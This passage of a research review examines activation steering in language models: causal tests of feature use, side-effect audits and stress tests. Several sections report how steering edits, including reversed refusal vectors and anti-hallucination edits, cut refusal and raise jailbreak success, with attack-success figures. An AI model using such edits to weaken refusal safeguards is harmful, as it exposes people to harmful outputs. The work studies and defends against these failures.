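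A vector could steer well without matching anything the model uses, so better steering doesn't fully answer the objection. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla found signs of such a mismatch in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Shukla computed steering vectors for 950 concepts with four methods at five layers. A vector's main sparse autoencoder features included those for its concept at most 0.4% of the time. The gradient-trained vectors had the largest effects on behaviour, yet were nearly perpendicular to the features for their own concepts. Sparse autoencoders are an imperfect measure, since they may split a concept into many features or miss it. Still, the result makes successful steering weaker evidence that the model itself uses a direction.

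Vectors can also have irregular effects when nobody designed them to. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder feature labelled as mentions of tennis. The unedited model wrote about baseball. With the edit at strength 1, it wrote about soccer and also mentioned basketball, and it wrote about tennis only at strength 2. Someone who tested only the lower strength would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the edit. This is much weaker evidence than Hewitt's, however, because the label may be too narrow.

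The layer sweeps showed that a vector's effect can vary between prompts as well as between strengths. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, Gao (2026) argues that a single global direction can't explain this variation. Gao instead proposes a central axis surrounded by a plane, only part of which is sensitive to steering.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a perfectly regular edit may not identify the direction that a model uses, because other vectors might work equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make the argument with a linear approximation. For small edits,

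change in the output scores ≈ αJv,

where the matrix J records how sensitive each score is to each number in the activation. If some vector n satisfies Jn = 0, then v and v + n have the same effect. Suppose, for instance, that the scores depend only on the first of two numbers. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) would then steer identically, though they point in very different directions.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with five traits including formality and truthfulness. They added random perpendicular vectors to a difference of means and scored the resulting text with classifiers. Average scores with and without the addition differed by about an eighth of a standard deviation. This small difference isn't very surprising, because the random vectors had length 1, which may be small compared with a difference of means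 at its natural length.

They also compared the difference of means with the first principal component. Their cosine similarity ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations. The most extreme case, for sentiment in Llama, is hard to interpret because two vectors that point in largely opposite directions would also give similar scores if neither had much effect. The theoretical argument is more convincing than this experiment, though it strictly applies only to edits small enough for the approximation to hold.

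*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes a control handle, which is all that successful steering establishes, from a variable in the model's own computation. To show that the direction is also such a variable, a researcher would want evidence that it works on other kinds of text, that its effects are specific, and ideally that interventions on it combine predictably with the rest of the computation.

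### Installation, removal and rescue

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) turned this distinction into a set of measurements. The idea is to edit a feature or direction only to values it takes on ordinary prompts. This partly answers Hewitt's request for a definition of naturalness, although it applies only to the size of an edit, not to the choice of direction.

The tests use pairs of prompts. The target prompt tends to produce the behaviour and the comparison prompt tends not to. For abstention, the target asks about a name the model doesn't know, and the comparison asks the same type of question about a name it does know. The natural contrast is the difference in behaviour between them:

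natural contrast = B(target) − B(comparison),

where B is the average level of the behaviour, such as the share of questions on which the model abstains.

Installation copies the feature's value from the target into the comparison prompt and measures how much of the behaviour comes with it:

installation = [B(comparison with target's value) − B(comparison)] / natural contrast.

A result of 1 means that the value is enough to reproduce the behaviour in full. Removal does the reverse:

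removal = [B(target) − B(target with comparison's value)] / natural contrast.

Here 1 means that the behaviour disappears when the target prompt loses its usual value.

Downstream rescue takes two edits. The first, at an earlier point in the model, changes both the feature and the behaviour on the target prompt. The second restores the feature to its original value at a later layer, with the first edit still in place. The ratio is

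rescue = [B(both edits) − B(first edit only)] / [B(target) − B(first edit only)].

Suppose the first edit lowers abstention from 80% to 60%, and restoring the feature brings it back to 75%. Restoring the feature recovers 15 of the 20 lost percentage points, so rescue is 0.75, and most of the first edit's effect must have passed through the feature. Che and Li use installation to measure whether the feature is enough to produce the behaviour, and the larger of removal and rescue to measure how much the model uses it.

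### The entity features retested

Che and Li applied these tests to the features for known and unknown names that Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma 2. They first repeated the published steering in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, with 400 questions about unknown names. Abstention rose from 33% to 79%, so the strong effect replicated. (With the original method of scoring, which searches for set phrases, the second figure would have been 92%.)

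They then set the "unknown" feature to chosen values on 400 new questions, editing only the last token of the name. The high value was the one the published steering reaches, about 25 times the median and well above any value the feature took without an edit.

| Value of the "unknown" feature | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8, maximum 31.7) | 37.0% |
| High natural value (15.5, about the 95th percentile) | 38.5% |
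| Value reached by the published steering (117.8) | 49.0% |

With the token held fixed, the feature clearly raised abstention only when Che and Li pushed it beyond its natural range. The extreme value added 12 percentage points, while the high natural value added only 1.5, which could easily be chance. Much of the gap between the 12 points and the published effect of 46 probably comes from the number of tokens edited, since the published method adds its vector at every token from the name to the end of the prompt. The experiment doesn't show what natural values at all those tokens would do.

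The test of the "known" feature used names that have a common and a rare form, such as the game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, asking with the common name instead of the rare one raised factual accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the entire activation from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while copying only the feature's value lowered it by 0.2 points. The activation at that layer and token therefore contained information that helps the model recall the fact, but the feature didn't encode it.

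Che and Li also ran installation and removal on 148 matched pairs of questions about known and unknown names. Gemma abstained on 45 of the known names and 86 of the unknown ones, a natural difference of 41. Installing the "unknown" feature's natural values increased abstentions on known names by 5, or 0.12 of that difference. The 95% interval, from −0.10 to 0.34, is consistent with a moderate contribution but rules out that this feature accounts for most of the difference at that token.

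The autoencoder may have picked a poor direction for a concept that the model does use. Che and Li therefore repeated the tests with a difference of means between unknown and known names, in Gemma and in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. On 400 pairs, Llama abstained for 120 known and 299 unknown names, a gap of 179. Installing the direction raised abstentions on known names from 120 to 280, which is 160/179 = 0.89 of the gap, but removing it lowered abstentions on unknown names only from 299 to 287, or 12/179 = 0.07. Gemma showed the opposite pattern, with installation at 11/41 = 0.27 and removal at 25/41 = 0.61.

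| What was edited | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | – |
| "Known" feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | – |
| Difference of means, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Difference of means, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Agreement features, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The direction in Llama would be useful for increasing abstention, and it works at natural values, but removing it at that token would barely reduce abstention. Neither result follows from the other, so increasing and reducing abstention need separate tests.

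### Can the tests succeed?

Low scores would mean little if the tests gave low scores to everything, so the last row of the table is a check on this. It covers grammar in Pythia-70M, a tiny model with 70 million parameters, which should give "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The nurse", and the reverse after "The nurses". Earlier work had identified 147 sparse autoencoder features involved in this task, and Che and Li tested them as a set on nouns that had not been used to select the features.

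The behaviour is the score for the singular verb minus the score for the plural one. It averaged −3.21 after plural nouns and 4.10 after singular ones. Installing the singular values after plural nouns raised the average from −3.21 to 3.71, which is 95% of the way to 4.10. Removal and rescue were also high, so the features suffice for the behaviour and play a large part in how the model produces it. Random sets of features of the same size changed the score by less than 0.7.

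A set of 147 features spread over six layers has a clear advantage over a single direction at one token, so the comparison with the entity features is uneven. The second control is a closer comparison. In the same Gemma model as the entity tests, Che and Li computed a refusal direction from prompts that differed only in whether they told the model to answer or to refuse. Setting the projection onto this direction at one token to its average on the refusal prompts raised refusals by 29 percentage points. So a natural-sized edit at one token can have a large effect, though this control used explicit instructions to refuse rather than harmful requests.

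The effect of editing the agreement features also depends on how a researcher writes the values into the model. Che and Li tried a second procedure that matched the requested feature values far more precisely, but installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the autoencoder's measurements of it, so two edits can produce the same feature values while changing the stream differently.

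### Backup routes and self-repair

A model may still use a direction that has a low removal score. If two components carry the same information, and either can produce the behaviour, removing one changes nothing. If the behaviour needs both components, removing either one stops it, even though neither can produce it alone. To work out these extreme cases, let two components a and b each be 0 on the comparison prompt and 1 on the target, and suppose that the earlier edit in the rescue test sets both to 0. The tests on a alone then give the following results.

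| How the behaviour depends on a and b | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Gemma's scores of 0.27, 0.61 and 0.09 resemble the second row. Llama's high installation and low removal scores resemble the first row, but its rescue score of 0.26 is lower than expected from simple duplication. The earlier edit in Llama may have acted mostly through other routes.

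Self-repair could also make both removal and rescue understate a direction's contribution, as Che and Li note. Earlier studies that disabled attention layers or heads found that later components can change their output to compensate. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found that models recall a fact through several paths, and that making a model get the fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons.

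An edit at one layer and token can understate how much a model relies on a direction. In the refusal control, setting the projection at one layer and token to its average on the answering prompts lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing the same direction at every layer and token lowered them by 45 points. The first result alone would suggest that refusal hardly depends on the direction. The second suggests a much larger role, although editing every layer also disturbs the model more and may affect more than refusal.

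### Activations that no prompt produces

An edit can keep one feature within its natural range and still make the whole activation unnatural. Similarly, a height of 190 centimetres and a weight of 40 kilograms are each unremarkable in a large population, but hardly anyone has both. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that an edited activation almost surely doesn't match any that a prompt could produce.

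The intuition is that a model accepts a finite number of prompts up to its maximum length, so prompts can produce only a finite number of activations at any layer. The space of possible activations is continuous, and prompts can reach almost none of its points. A shifted activation is therefore very unlikely to land exactly on another reachable point.

Since a difference of means comes from the model's own activations, Mishra and colleagues had to show that it doesn't arrange such coincidences. They define

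g(θ) = ‖natural activation on one prompt − steered activation on another‖²,

where θ stands for the model's weights. With the smooth functions common in transformers, g has a property called real analyticity, which means that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. It then suffices to construct one set of weights for which g isn't zero. The result holds for randomly initialised weights and survives any finite amount of ordinary training. Someone could design a vector to force a match at one token, but the activations would almost surely separate again at the next.

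They also tested three chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. The algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one gives the right activation, then moves to the second position. It recovered the original prompts from unedited activations in all three models, but failed at the first token whenever a steering vector was present. The nearest match was usually the original prompt, which produced the unsteered answer.

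Mishra and colleagues put dozens of examples of steered answers in the prompt, but this didn't reproduce the steered activations. One model began to answer in a similar way while its activations moved further from the steered ones, so similar answers can evidently come from different internal states.

The theorem concerns exact matches, which limits its practical meaning. Even an edit too small to change a single word would produce an activation that no prompt produces. The practical question is whether the edited activation is close enough to natural ones for the later layers to process it normally, and Mishra and colleagues leave a general treatment of closeness to future work. The theorem also ignores that real computers round numbers, though the experimental results held in a heavily rounded model.

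Their main conclusion is that if adding a vector to a model's activations makes it misbehave in a safety test, the result is evidence about what someone with access to those activations can do, but doesn't show that a user could cause the same behavior with a prompt.

### What this means for using edits

A developer who only wants a model to abstain more often can use an edit that bypasses the model's usual mechanism, provided the outputs are good and the side effects are small. The mechanism matters when the developer wants to draw a further conclusion, such as that a low reading on a direction means the behaviour won't occur, or that deleting the direction has eliminated it. The second conclusion would be wrong for Llama's abstention direction, at least when the direction is deleted at a single token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that an edit may succeed by changing several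 features at once or by exploiting an unintended pathway, so a successful edit is evidence of causal influence but doesn't explain the behaviour.

Che and Li recommend reporting how the values reached by an edit compare with the natural range, which only requires recording the same direction on ordinary prompts. Activation capping, for example, stays within that range by design, because it raises a projection only to a level that most ordinary replies already exceed. Other edits go far beyond it. Inference-time intervention moves each selected attention head by 15 standard deviations, and the published entity steering takes its feature to almost four times the highest value seen without an edit.

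Edits that push representations beyond their natural range can still be useful, but tests of the unedited model or of a weaker edit are poor evidence of their effects. They therefore need testing at the strength, layers and tokens at which they will be used, on both ordinary requests and the requests they are meant to change.

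## Audits of side effects on other behaviours

Most trials of an edit check only one or two other behaviours, such as over-refusal or general knowledge. Such trials miss changes nobody thought to test for, such as a shift in a model's political answers after an edit meant to reduce hallucination. Two audits from 2026 tested many edits against long lists of behaviours, one mainly with existing safety tests and the other with AI ratings of written answers.

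### Five editing methods and 18 datasets

In SteeringSafety, Siu and colleagues used five methods to compute edits for each of five targets in three main models: Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Two targets were intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the supplied text, and extrinsic hallucination, which makes claims that neither the text nor the training data supports. Two others were types of social bias. The fifth was refusal, which the edits suppressed to test how robust it is. Suppressing refusal changed nearly every other behaviour measured.

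After each edit, Siu and colleagues reran the tests for the other behaviours. These included reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgement, and four "social behaviours": sycophancy, favouring certain brands, claiming human traits, and trying to keep the user talking. They then computed two scores. The first covers the datasets for the target behaviour:

effectiveness = average of (score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

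An edit that raises a score from 0.60 to 0.70 closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, so its effectiveness is 0.25. The second score covers all the other datasets:

entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²).

If three other scores change by +3, −4 and 0 percentage points, entanglement is √(25/3), or about 2.9 points. Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling out, but it also means that improvements in other behaviours raise entanglement as much as declines of the same size.

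Edits against extrinsic hallucination had almost no effect in Gemma and Qwen. In Llama, two methods improved accuracy by about 50% in relative terms, but the edited models still scored only 11% to 12% on the validation questions. Results for intrinsic hallucination depended heavily on the model and method.

Siu and colleagues also divide effectiveness by entanglement. For hallucination, this ratio exceeded 1 in only 2 of the 15 combinations of method and model, though 1 isn't a natural break-even point because the two scores use different units. A negative ratio means that the edits made hallucination worse on average. This happened with four of the five methods in Gemma, even though Siu and colleagues had chosen the settings that did best on validation questions.

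Three of the methods add a vector. In 11 of their 18 searches for hallucination edits, the selected strength was at one end of the range tested, so a wider search might have found better edits. Stronger edits might also have had larger side effects.

Reasoning scores hardly moved, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed most, by more than 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. The smaller tests of social behaviours may explain part of this difference. Each had about 110 prompts, while the two main reasoning tests had 448 and 500 questions. If an edit changed a tenth of the answers at random, the score would typically move by about 3 points on 110 prompts but only 1.4 on 500. An AI judge also scored the social behaviours, and its agreement with people was 0.71 (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), lower than that of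 the judges for refusal (0.92) and extrinsic hallucination (0.86). Neither problem explains the changes in moral and political answers, which were each tested with 750 questions and no judge.

The political test measures whether a model agrees more with a left-leaning or a right-leaning opinion. Edits to reduce intrinsic hallucination moved Gemma to the left and Llama to the right. Across the benchmark, hallucination edits shifted political answers by as much as 28% to the left and 25% to the right, and the shifts were largest without the divergence filter. Both Gemma and Llama hallucinated less after these edits, so a developer who measured only hallucination would have judged both edits successful.

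Side effects also varied by method. In Llama, a PCA-based edit against extrinsic hallucination also reduced intrinsic hallucination, while a difference-of-means edit increased it. A developer who switches to another method or model therefore needs to repeat the audit.

Gating reduced side effects compared with unfiltered edits but did not eliminate them. With a gated edit against intrinsic hallucination, Llama answered more harmful requests, gave far more biased answers and did worse on moral questions. The gate must have opened on many prompts for which it should have stayed closed.

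### Steering one behaviour and rating 67

Ong, Sim and colleagues measured side effects on a finer scale in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026). They listed 67 behaviours, from asking clarifying questions and using analogies to refusing borderline requests, and computed a difference-of-means vector for each. They kept only the vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they targeted, which left 52 in each of two Gemma 3 models (4 and 12 billion parameters) and 47 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. They then recorded each edit's effect on every behaviour in a matrix, with a row for each edited behaviour and a column for each measured one.

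One cell, for example, holds the effect of steering towards thoroughness on how openly the model discloses uncertainty. Ong and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. They find the widest range of strengths, from suppressing thoroughness to increasing it, at which the text stays fluent.
2. They choose five evenly spaced strengths in that range and generate four answers at each, which gives 20 answers per prompt. There are 96 prompts in six sets, such as coding questions, upset customers and borderline-harmful requests.
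3. A judge model with 31 billion parameters rates how openly each answer discloses uncertainty, from 1 to 4.
4. For each prompt, they fit a straight line to the 20 ratings. The slope is the change in rating per unit of strength.
5. They average the 96 slopes and multiply the result by the width of the range.

If the strengths run from −0.04 to 0.04, as fractions of the typical activation length, and the average slope is 3, the cell's value is 0.08 × 3 = 0.24 points. The full matrix required about 128,000 answers per model, with 67 ratings for each.

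Ong and colleagues call two behaviours linked if the average slope differs from zero by more than chance would explain, after a correction for testing thousands of pairs.

| | Gemma 3, 4 billion | Gemma 3, 12 billion | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs significantly linked | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median change among linked pairs | 0.20 points | 0.25 points | 0.25 points |
| Linked pairs that change by over half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

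Side effects were therefore common but usually small. In a small control test, random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength, so steering in general doesn't explain the links. But the figures in the table cover the range from strongest suppression to strongest increase. An operator who steers the unedited model in one direction would see roughly half that change, or about 0.1 points for a typical linked pair, which few users would notice in a single answer.

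Some effects were much larger. Steering the smaller Gemma model towards explaining its policies raised its rating for initiative (volunteering suggestions that the user didn't ask for) by 1.09 points.

The larger Gemma model had more linked pairs than the smaller one, so these results show no sign that side effects fade as models grow. The difference may arise because Ong and colleagues edited the larger model more strongly, since it stayed fluent at higher strengths. Siu and colleagues also tested two smaller Qwen models, with results broadly similar to those for their 7-billion-parameter one. No edited model in either audit had more than 12 billion parameters.

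A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Many edits made the model either more elaborate, with more initiative, examples and step-by-step explanation, or terser. The pattern remained after Ong and colleagues corrected the ratings for answer length. In the unedited models' answers, the strongest pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variance in ratings, so the judge doesn't simply rate these behaviours as one.

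A developer can partly check for this pattern by comparing how much the edited and unedited models elaborate. This check would still miss many side effects, because for about half of the linked pairs, most of the effect remained after Ong and colleagues removed the pattern. In the Gemma models, the pattern accounted for less than half of the effect on four core safety behaviours.

All these results depend on AI ratings. A second judge from another model family ranked a sample of answers very similarly (correlation 0.93). The human check was much weaker. One of the researchers edited ratings drafted by a language model for answers on 15 behaviours, without seeing the judge's scores. The resulting ratings reached the agreed level of correlation on only four behaviours. The audit is therefore good evidence that edits change AI judges' ratings, but weaker evidence about what people would notice.

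### Forecasting side effects

Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible explanation for why an edit for one behaviour changes so many others. If a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, their directions must overlap, so pushing the activation along one direction also moves it along others. In the simplest version of this idea, the cosine similarity between two steering vectors should predict how steering one behaviour affects the other.

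Ong and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between two behaviours' steering vectors is a poor guide to side effects, partly because these can run in opposite directions. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Where steering either behaviour significantly changed the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs. Cosine similarity gets one of the signs wrong in these pairs because it makes the same prediction whichever behaviour is steered. It explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects for behaviours left out of the fitting, and the best variant explained 23%.

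Developers sometimes check whether a steering vector is similar to the refusal direction before using it. In all three models, the correlation between this similarity and the measured change in refusal was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A vector nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction can therefore still weaken refusal.

To forecast side effects, Ong and colleagues separate the direction that produces a behaviour from the direction that reveals it. They use only 1,300 to 2,000 answers from the unedited model. From these they train a linear probe r for each behaviour, which predicts the judge's rating from the activation at a later layer. They also fit a matrix W that predicts the activation at that later layer from the activation at the layer where the edit will go. For an edit v_A and a measured behaviour B, the forecast is

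side effect of A on B = (Wv_A)·r_B.

For example, let v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0.6, 0.8), with probes r_A = (1, −1) and r_B = (1, 1), and suppose W leaves vectors unchanged. The forecast effect of A on B is (1, 0)·(1, 1) = 1, and that of B on A is (0.6, 0.8)·(1, −1) = −0.2. The two forecasts can therefore have opposite signs, even though the cosine similarity of v_A and v_B is 0.6 in either order.

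Ong and colleagues flagged the 10% of pairs with the largest forecast effects. The forecast had the right sign for 68%, 78% and 71% of these pairs in the three models, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Plain cosine similarity had the right sign for 66%, 75% and 67% of the pairs it flagged, and chance could easily explain the difference. Cosine similarity fails on opposite effects, but this barely lowers its accuracy here because most pairs don't have them.

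The method has a clearer advantage in ranking the side effects of a new edit. Its rankings correlated with the measured ones at 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. It can also cover behaviours that have no working steering vector.

But the flagged pairs included only 18% to 23% of the largest measured effects. A developer would have to flag half of all pairs to catch 62% to 69% of these effects. So the forecast can help developers decide what to test first, but it can't replace testing.

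The size of a side effect depended more on which behaviour Ong and colleagues measured than on which one they edited. The measured behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variance in size, while the edited behaviour explained 5% to 15%. One audit of a model therefore gives a developer a useful list of behaviours to recheck after any later edit.

### Hallucination and refusal

Editing a model to reduce hallucination could make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) tested two such edits on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. One was inference-time intervention, and the other was TruthX, which shifts activations along a learned "truthful" direction. Both made the model more truthful on TruthfulQA, but also made it answer more of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and StrongReject.

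Mahmoud and colleagues then looked for a single direction for hallucination. They trained a rank-1 adapter on TruthfulQA questions with wrong answers, which gave them a vector that made the model less accurate. Steering the other way had the following effects:

| Strength away from hallucination | TruthfulQA accuracy | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
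| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Up to strength 2, accuracy and refusal changed little. At strength 5, the model answered about 70% of the harmful requests, yet its accuracy was still only 26.1%. A large push in any direction might disrupt refusal, so a comparison with random vectors of the same length would help show whether the effect is specific to truthfulness.

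Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the trade-off to attention heads that matter for both behaviours. To find them, they disabled one head at a time and computed

influence = fall in log p(wrong answer) − fall in log p(right answer).

If disabling a head lowers the log-probability of the wrong answer by 0.5 and that of the correct answer by 0.1, its influence is 0.4, which means the head favours the wrong answer. The researchers measured each head's influence on refusal in the same way, using pairs of refusing and harmful answers. Some heads influenced both behaviours, and the edit towards truthfulness also reduced the activity of heads that support refusal. When the researchers disabled the 20 shared heads with the most influence, the model answered many more harmful requests.

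This experiment shows that the shared heads matter for refusal, but is weaker evidence that they cause the trade-off. Both searches used questions that the model had to answer with "A" or "B", so a head that helps the model choose a letter could influence both sets of results without representing truth or harm. Testing the heads on freely written answers would help rule this out.

Their remedy protects refusal while a developer fine-tunes the model. They train a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of the attention heads and pick out features linked to refusal but not to hallucination. At each training step, they remove the part of the weight update that lies along the refusal features:

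g′ = g − (projection of g onto the refusal features),

where g is the original update. If the update is (3, 2) and refusal lies along the second axis, only (3, 0) remains, so training can still change the model in other ways.

They fine-tuned the Llama model on common-sense questions, both with ordinary low-rank adapters and with the remedy:

| Training | Accuracy on common-sense questions | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongReject |
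|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Low-rank adapters | 80.8% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| With the remedy | 82.7% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The ordinary adapters did little damage here, so this was an easy test. In a harder one, a tenth of the training examples were harmful requests with harmful answers. Attack success on AdvBench then reached 55% with ordinary adapters but only 4% with the remedy. Protecting random features instead left attack success at 40%, so the choice of features mattered. The remedy also raised TruthfulQA accuracy from 34.8% to 36.5% after training on harmless data. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the remedy only for fine-tuning, so it might not work for the run-time edits that revealed the trade-off.

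The trade-off doesn't apply to every edit meant to reduce hallucination. Siu and colleagues found that successful edits usually had few side effects, with the important exception of the gated edit that made Llama answer more harmful requests. Their divergence filter may exclude edit strengths like those at which Mahmoud and colleagues saw refusal collapse.

### Prompts on which an edit fails or reverses

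An average can hide prompts on which an edit does nothing or has the opposite effect. According to Ong and colleagues, Tan and colleagues showed in 2024 that steering directions may generalise unreliably across prompts. Later work found the same weakness. In Gadgil and colleagues' layer sweeps, for example, editing the best fixed layer failed on a quarter of Llama's prompts.

Ong and colleagues used a vector only if it significantly changed its target behaviour in at least one of the six prompt sets and didn't significantly change it in the wrong direction in any of them. Of the 67 behaviours, 15 had no usable vector in each Gemma model and 20 had none in Qwen.

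Side effects can also vary between prompts. An average change of 0.24 points could mean a change of 0.24 on every prompt, or 0.96 on a quarter of prompts and none on the rest. When Ong and colleagues computed the matrix separately from two halves of the prompts, the averages agreed well, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. In the smaller Gemma model, however, the differences between prompt sets had a correlation of only 0.28. So the matrix is a reasonable guide to an edit's average side effects, but not to which kinds of prompts they appear on. A developer who plans to use an edit for customer support should test it on support conversations.

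### What multiple-choice tests can miss

Siu and colleagues had the models produce one token for each multiple-choice question and at most 64 tokens for other tasks. Their finding that reasoning barely changes is therefore based on which option a model picks immediately, and it provides little evidence about whether an edited model can still work through a long problem. If an edit added a 1% chance of a mistake at each step of a solution, a one-step test would hardly detect it, but about 40% of 50-step solutions would contain at least one extra mistake (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

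Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers, in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. In their November 2026 report, *Ghost Hunt*, they warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. In Liu and colleagues' preference trial, for example, doubling the strength of the edit made written answers much worse without lowering average scores on standard tests.

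Multiple-choice scores can also fail to distinguish a change in the model's preferred answer from a failure to follow the answer format. If an edited model replies with something other than one of the listed options, a test that searches the reply for the right option will count it as wrong, even if the model still favours the right answer. Siu and colleagues saw such invalid replies on the political questions, so they compared the probabilities of the two options there instead. This measures shifts in opinion separately, but it leaves out format failures, which users would also encounter.

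## Stress tests of edited models

The audits of side effects mostly used ordinary requests and undisguised harmful ones. A developer could edit a model for a harmless purpose, confirm that it still refuses plain harmful requests, and release it without learning that jailbreaks now succeed more often. Three trials from early 2026 tested for this kind of damage. Unlike the defences described earlier, most of the edits in these trials had goals unrelated to jailbreaks, such as better formatting or fewer needless refusals.

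### Three levels of specificity

Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call an edit specific if it changes only the behaviour it targets. They test specificity at three levels, for two kinds of edit:

| Level | What an edit against over-refusal should preserve | What an edit for faithfulness to supplied text should preserve |
|---|---|---|
| General | Fluency, general knowledge, maths | Fluency, general knowledge, maths |
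| Control | Refusing plain harmful requests | Answering from memory when there is no text |
| Robustness | Refusing harmful requests with jailbreak prefixes | Answering from memory when the text is irrelevant |

Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks in their overview, most checked general specificity, only one fully checked control specificity, and none checked robustness.

Goyal and Daumé III compared five editing methods on four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The methods were the difference of means, a linear classifier, two kinds of gradient-trained edit, and partial orthogonalisation, which removes part of the refusal direction from the edit. They computed each edit from 256 examples and chose the strength at which the model best answered harmless requests but not harmful ones. For the robustness test, they combined 25 jailbreak prefixes with 100 harmful requests to make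 2,500 prompts.

The table shows results for the difference of means on Llama 3.1 8B. "Safety" is 1 minus a classifier's harmfulness score for the answers, and "fluency" is the negative of the text's perplexity (how unpredictable the text is).

| Test | Unedited | Change after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Answering harmless requests that look harmful | 0.84 | +0.08 |
| The same, on a harder benchmark | 0.43 | +0.15 |
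| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.55 | −0.07 |
| School maths | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| Fluency | −3.84 | −0.04 |
| Safety on plain harmful requests | 0.97 | −0.04 |
| Safety with jailbreak prefixes | 0.55 | −0.28 |

Without the last row, the edit looks like a fair bargain. With jailbreak prefixes, however, safety fell by half, from 0.55 to 0.27.

Safety with jailbreak prefixes fell by 0.05 to 0.30 in all 20 combinations of method and model. The smallest loss came from a gradient-trained vector on Qwen, but that vector hardly reduced over-refusal and lowered the MMLU score by 0.29. Goyal and Daumé III describe the losses on Llama 3.1 as 35% to 55%, but these are relative figures, and the absolute losses were 0.19 to 0.30.

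### Misled by irrelevant text

The same weakness appeared in the faithfulness trial, which involved no attacker. The edit is meant to make a model follow a supplied text that contradicts what it learned in training. Asked who won the 1994 US college basketball championship, for instance, the model should answer "Duke" if the text says so, even though it learned that Arkansas won. If the text is about the 1996 champion, the model should ignore it and answer from memory.

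When edited with the difference of means, the 8-billion-parameter Llama followed contradicting texts 52% of the time, up from 35%. Its accuracy without a text barely changed (49% to 48%), but its accuracy with an irrelevant text fell from 46% to 25%. Accuracy with irrelevant texts fell in all 20 combinations, by 10 to 25 percentage points. In Qwen, this accuracy fell from 25% to between 1% and 8%.

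The training examples help explain this, because they contained either a text that the model should follow or no text, so nothing in them distinguished relevant texts from irrelevant ones. A developer who wants a model to rely more on retrieved documents should test it with documents that don't answer the question.

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, test whether an edit's intended effect survives changes to the prompt. They fix the edit's strength once, then divide the probability of the intended answer on changed prompts by its probability on clean ones, and judge each edit by its worst ratio. For edits that target refusal, only one of eight combinations of model and method passed. The worst ratios all came from encoded prompts, on which the probability fell to about 50%, as if the model were guessing between two options. Some of these models may be unable to read encoded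 text, in which case the low ratios would be weak evidence about the edits.

### Edits a developer might release

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who adds a vector to make a product more useful, and attackers who can only send text. They tested two edits on Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion) and Gemma (7 billion). For the compliance edit, they used 100 harmless instructions to compute a refusal vector of the kind Lee and colleagues computed, then reversed it. The JSON edit makes the model answer in JSON, a structured format that other software can read. Its vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on 400 instructions with and without a request for JSON.

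The compliance edit reduced refusals of harmless requests from 9% to 6% in Llama 2, from 2% to 0% in Llama 3 and from 18% to 1% in Gemma. The JSON edit raised the share of valid JSON answers by 6 to 13 percentage points.

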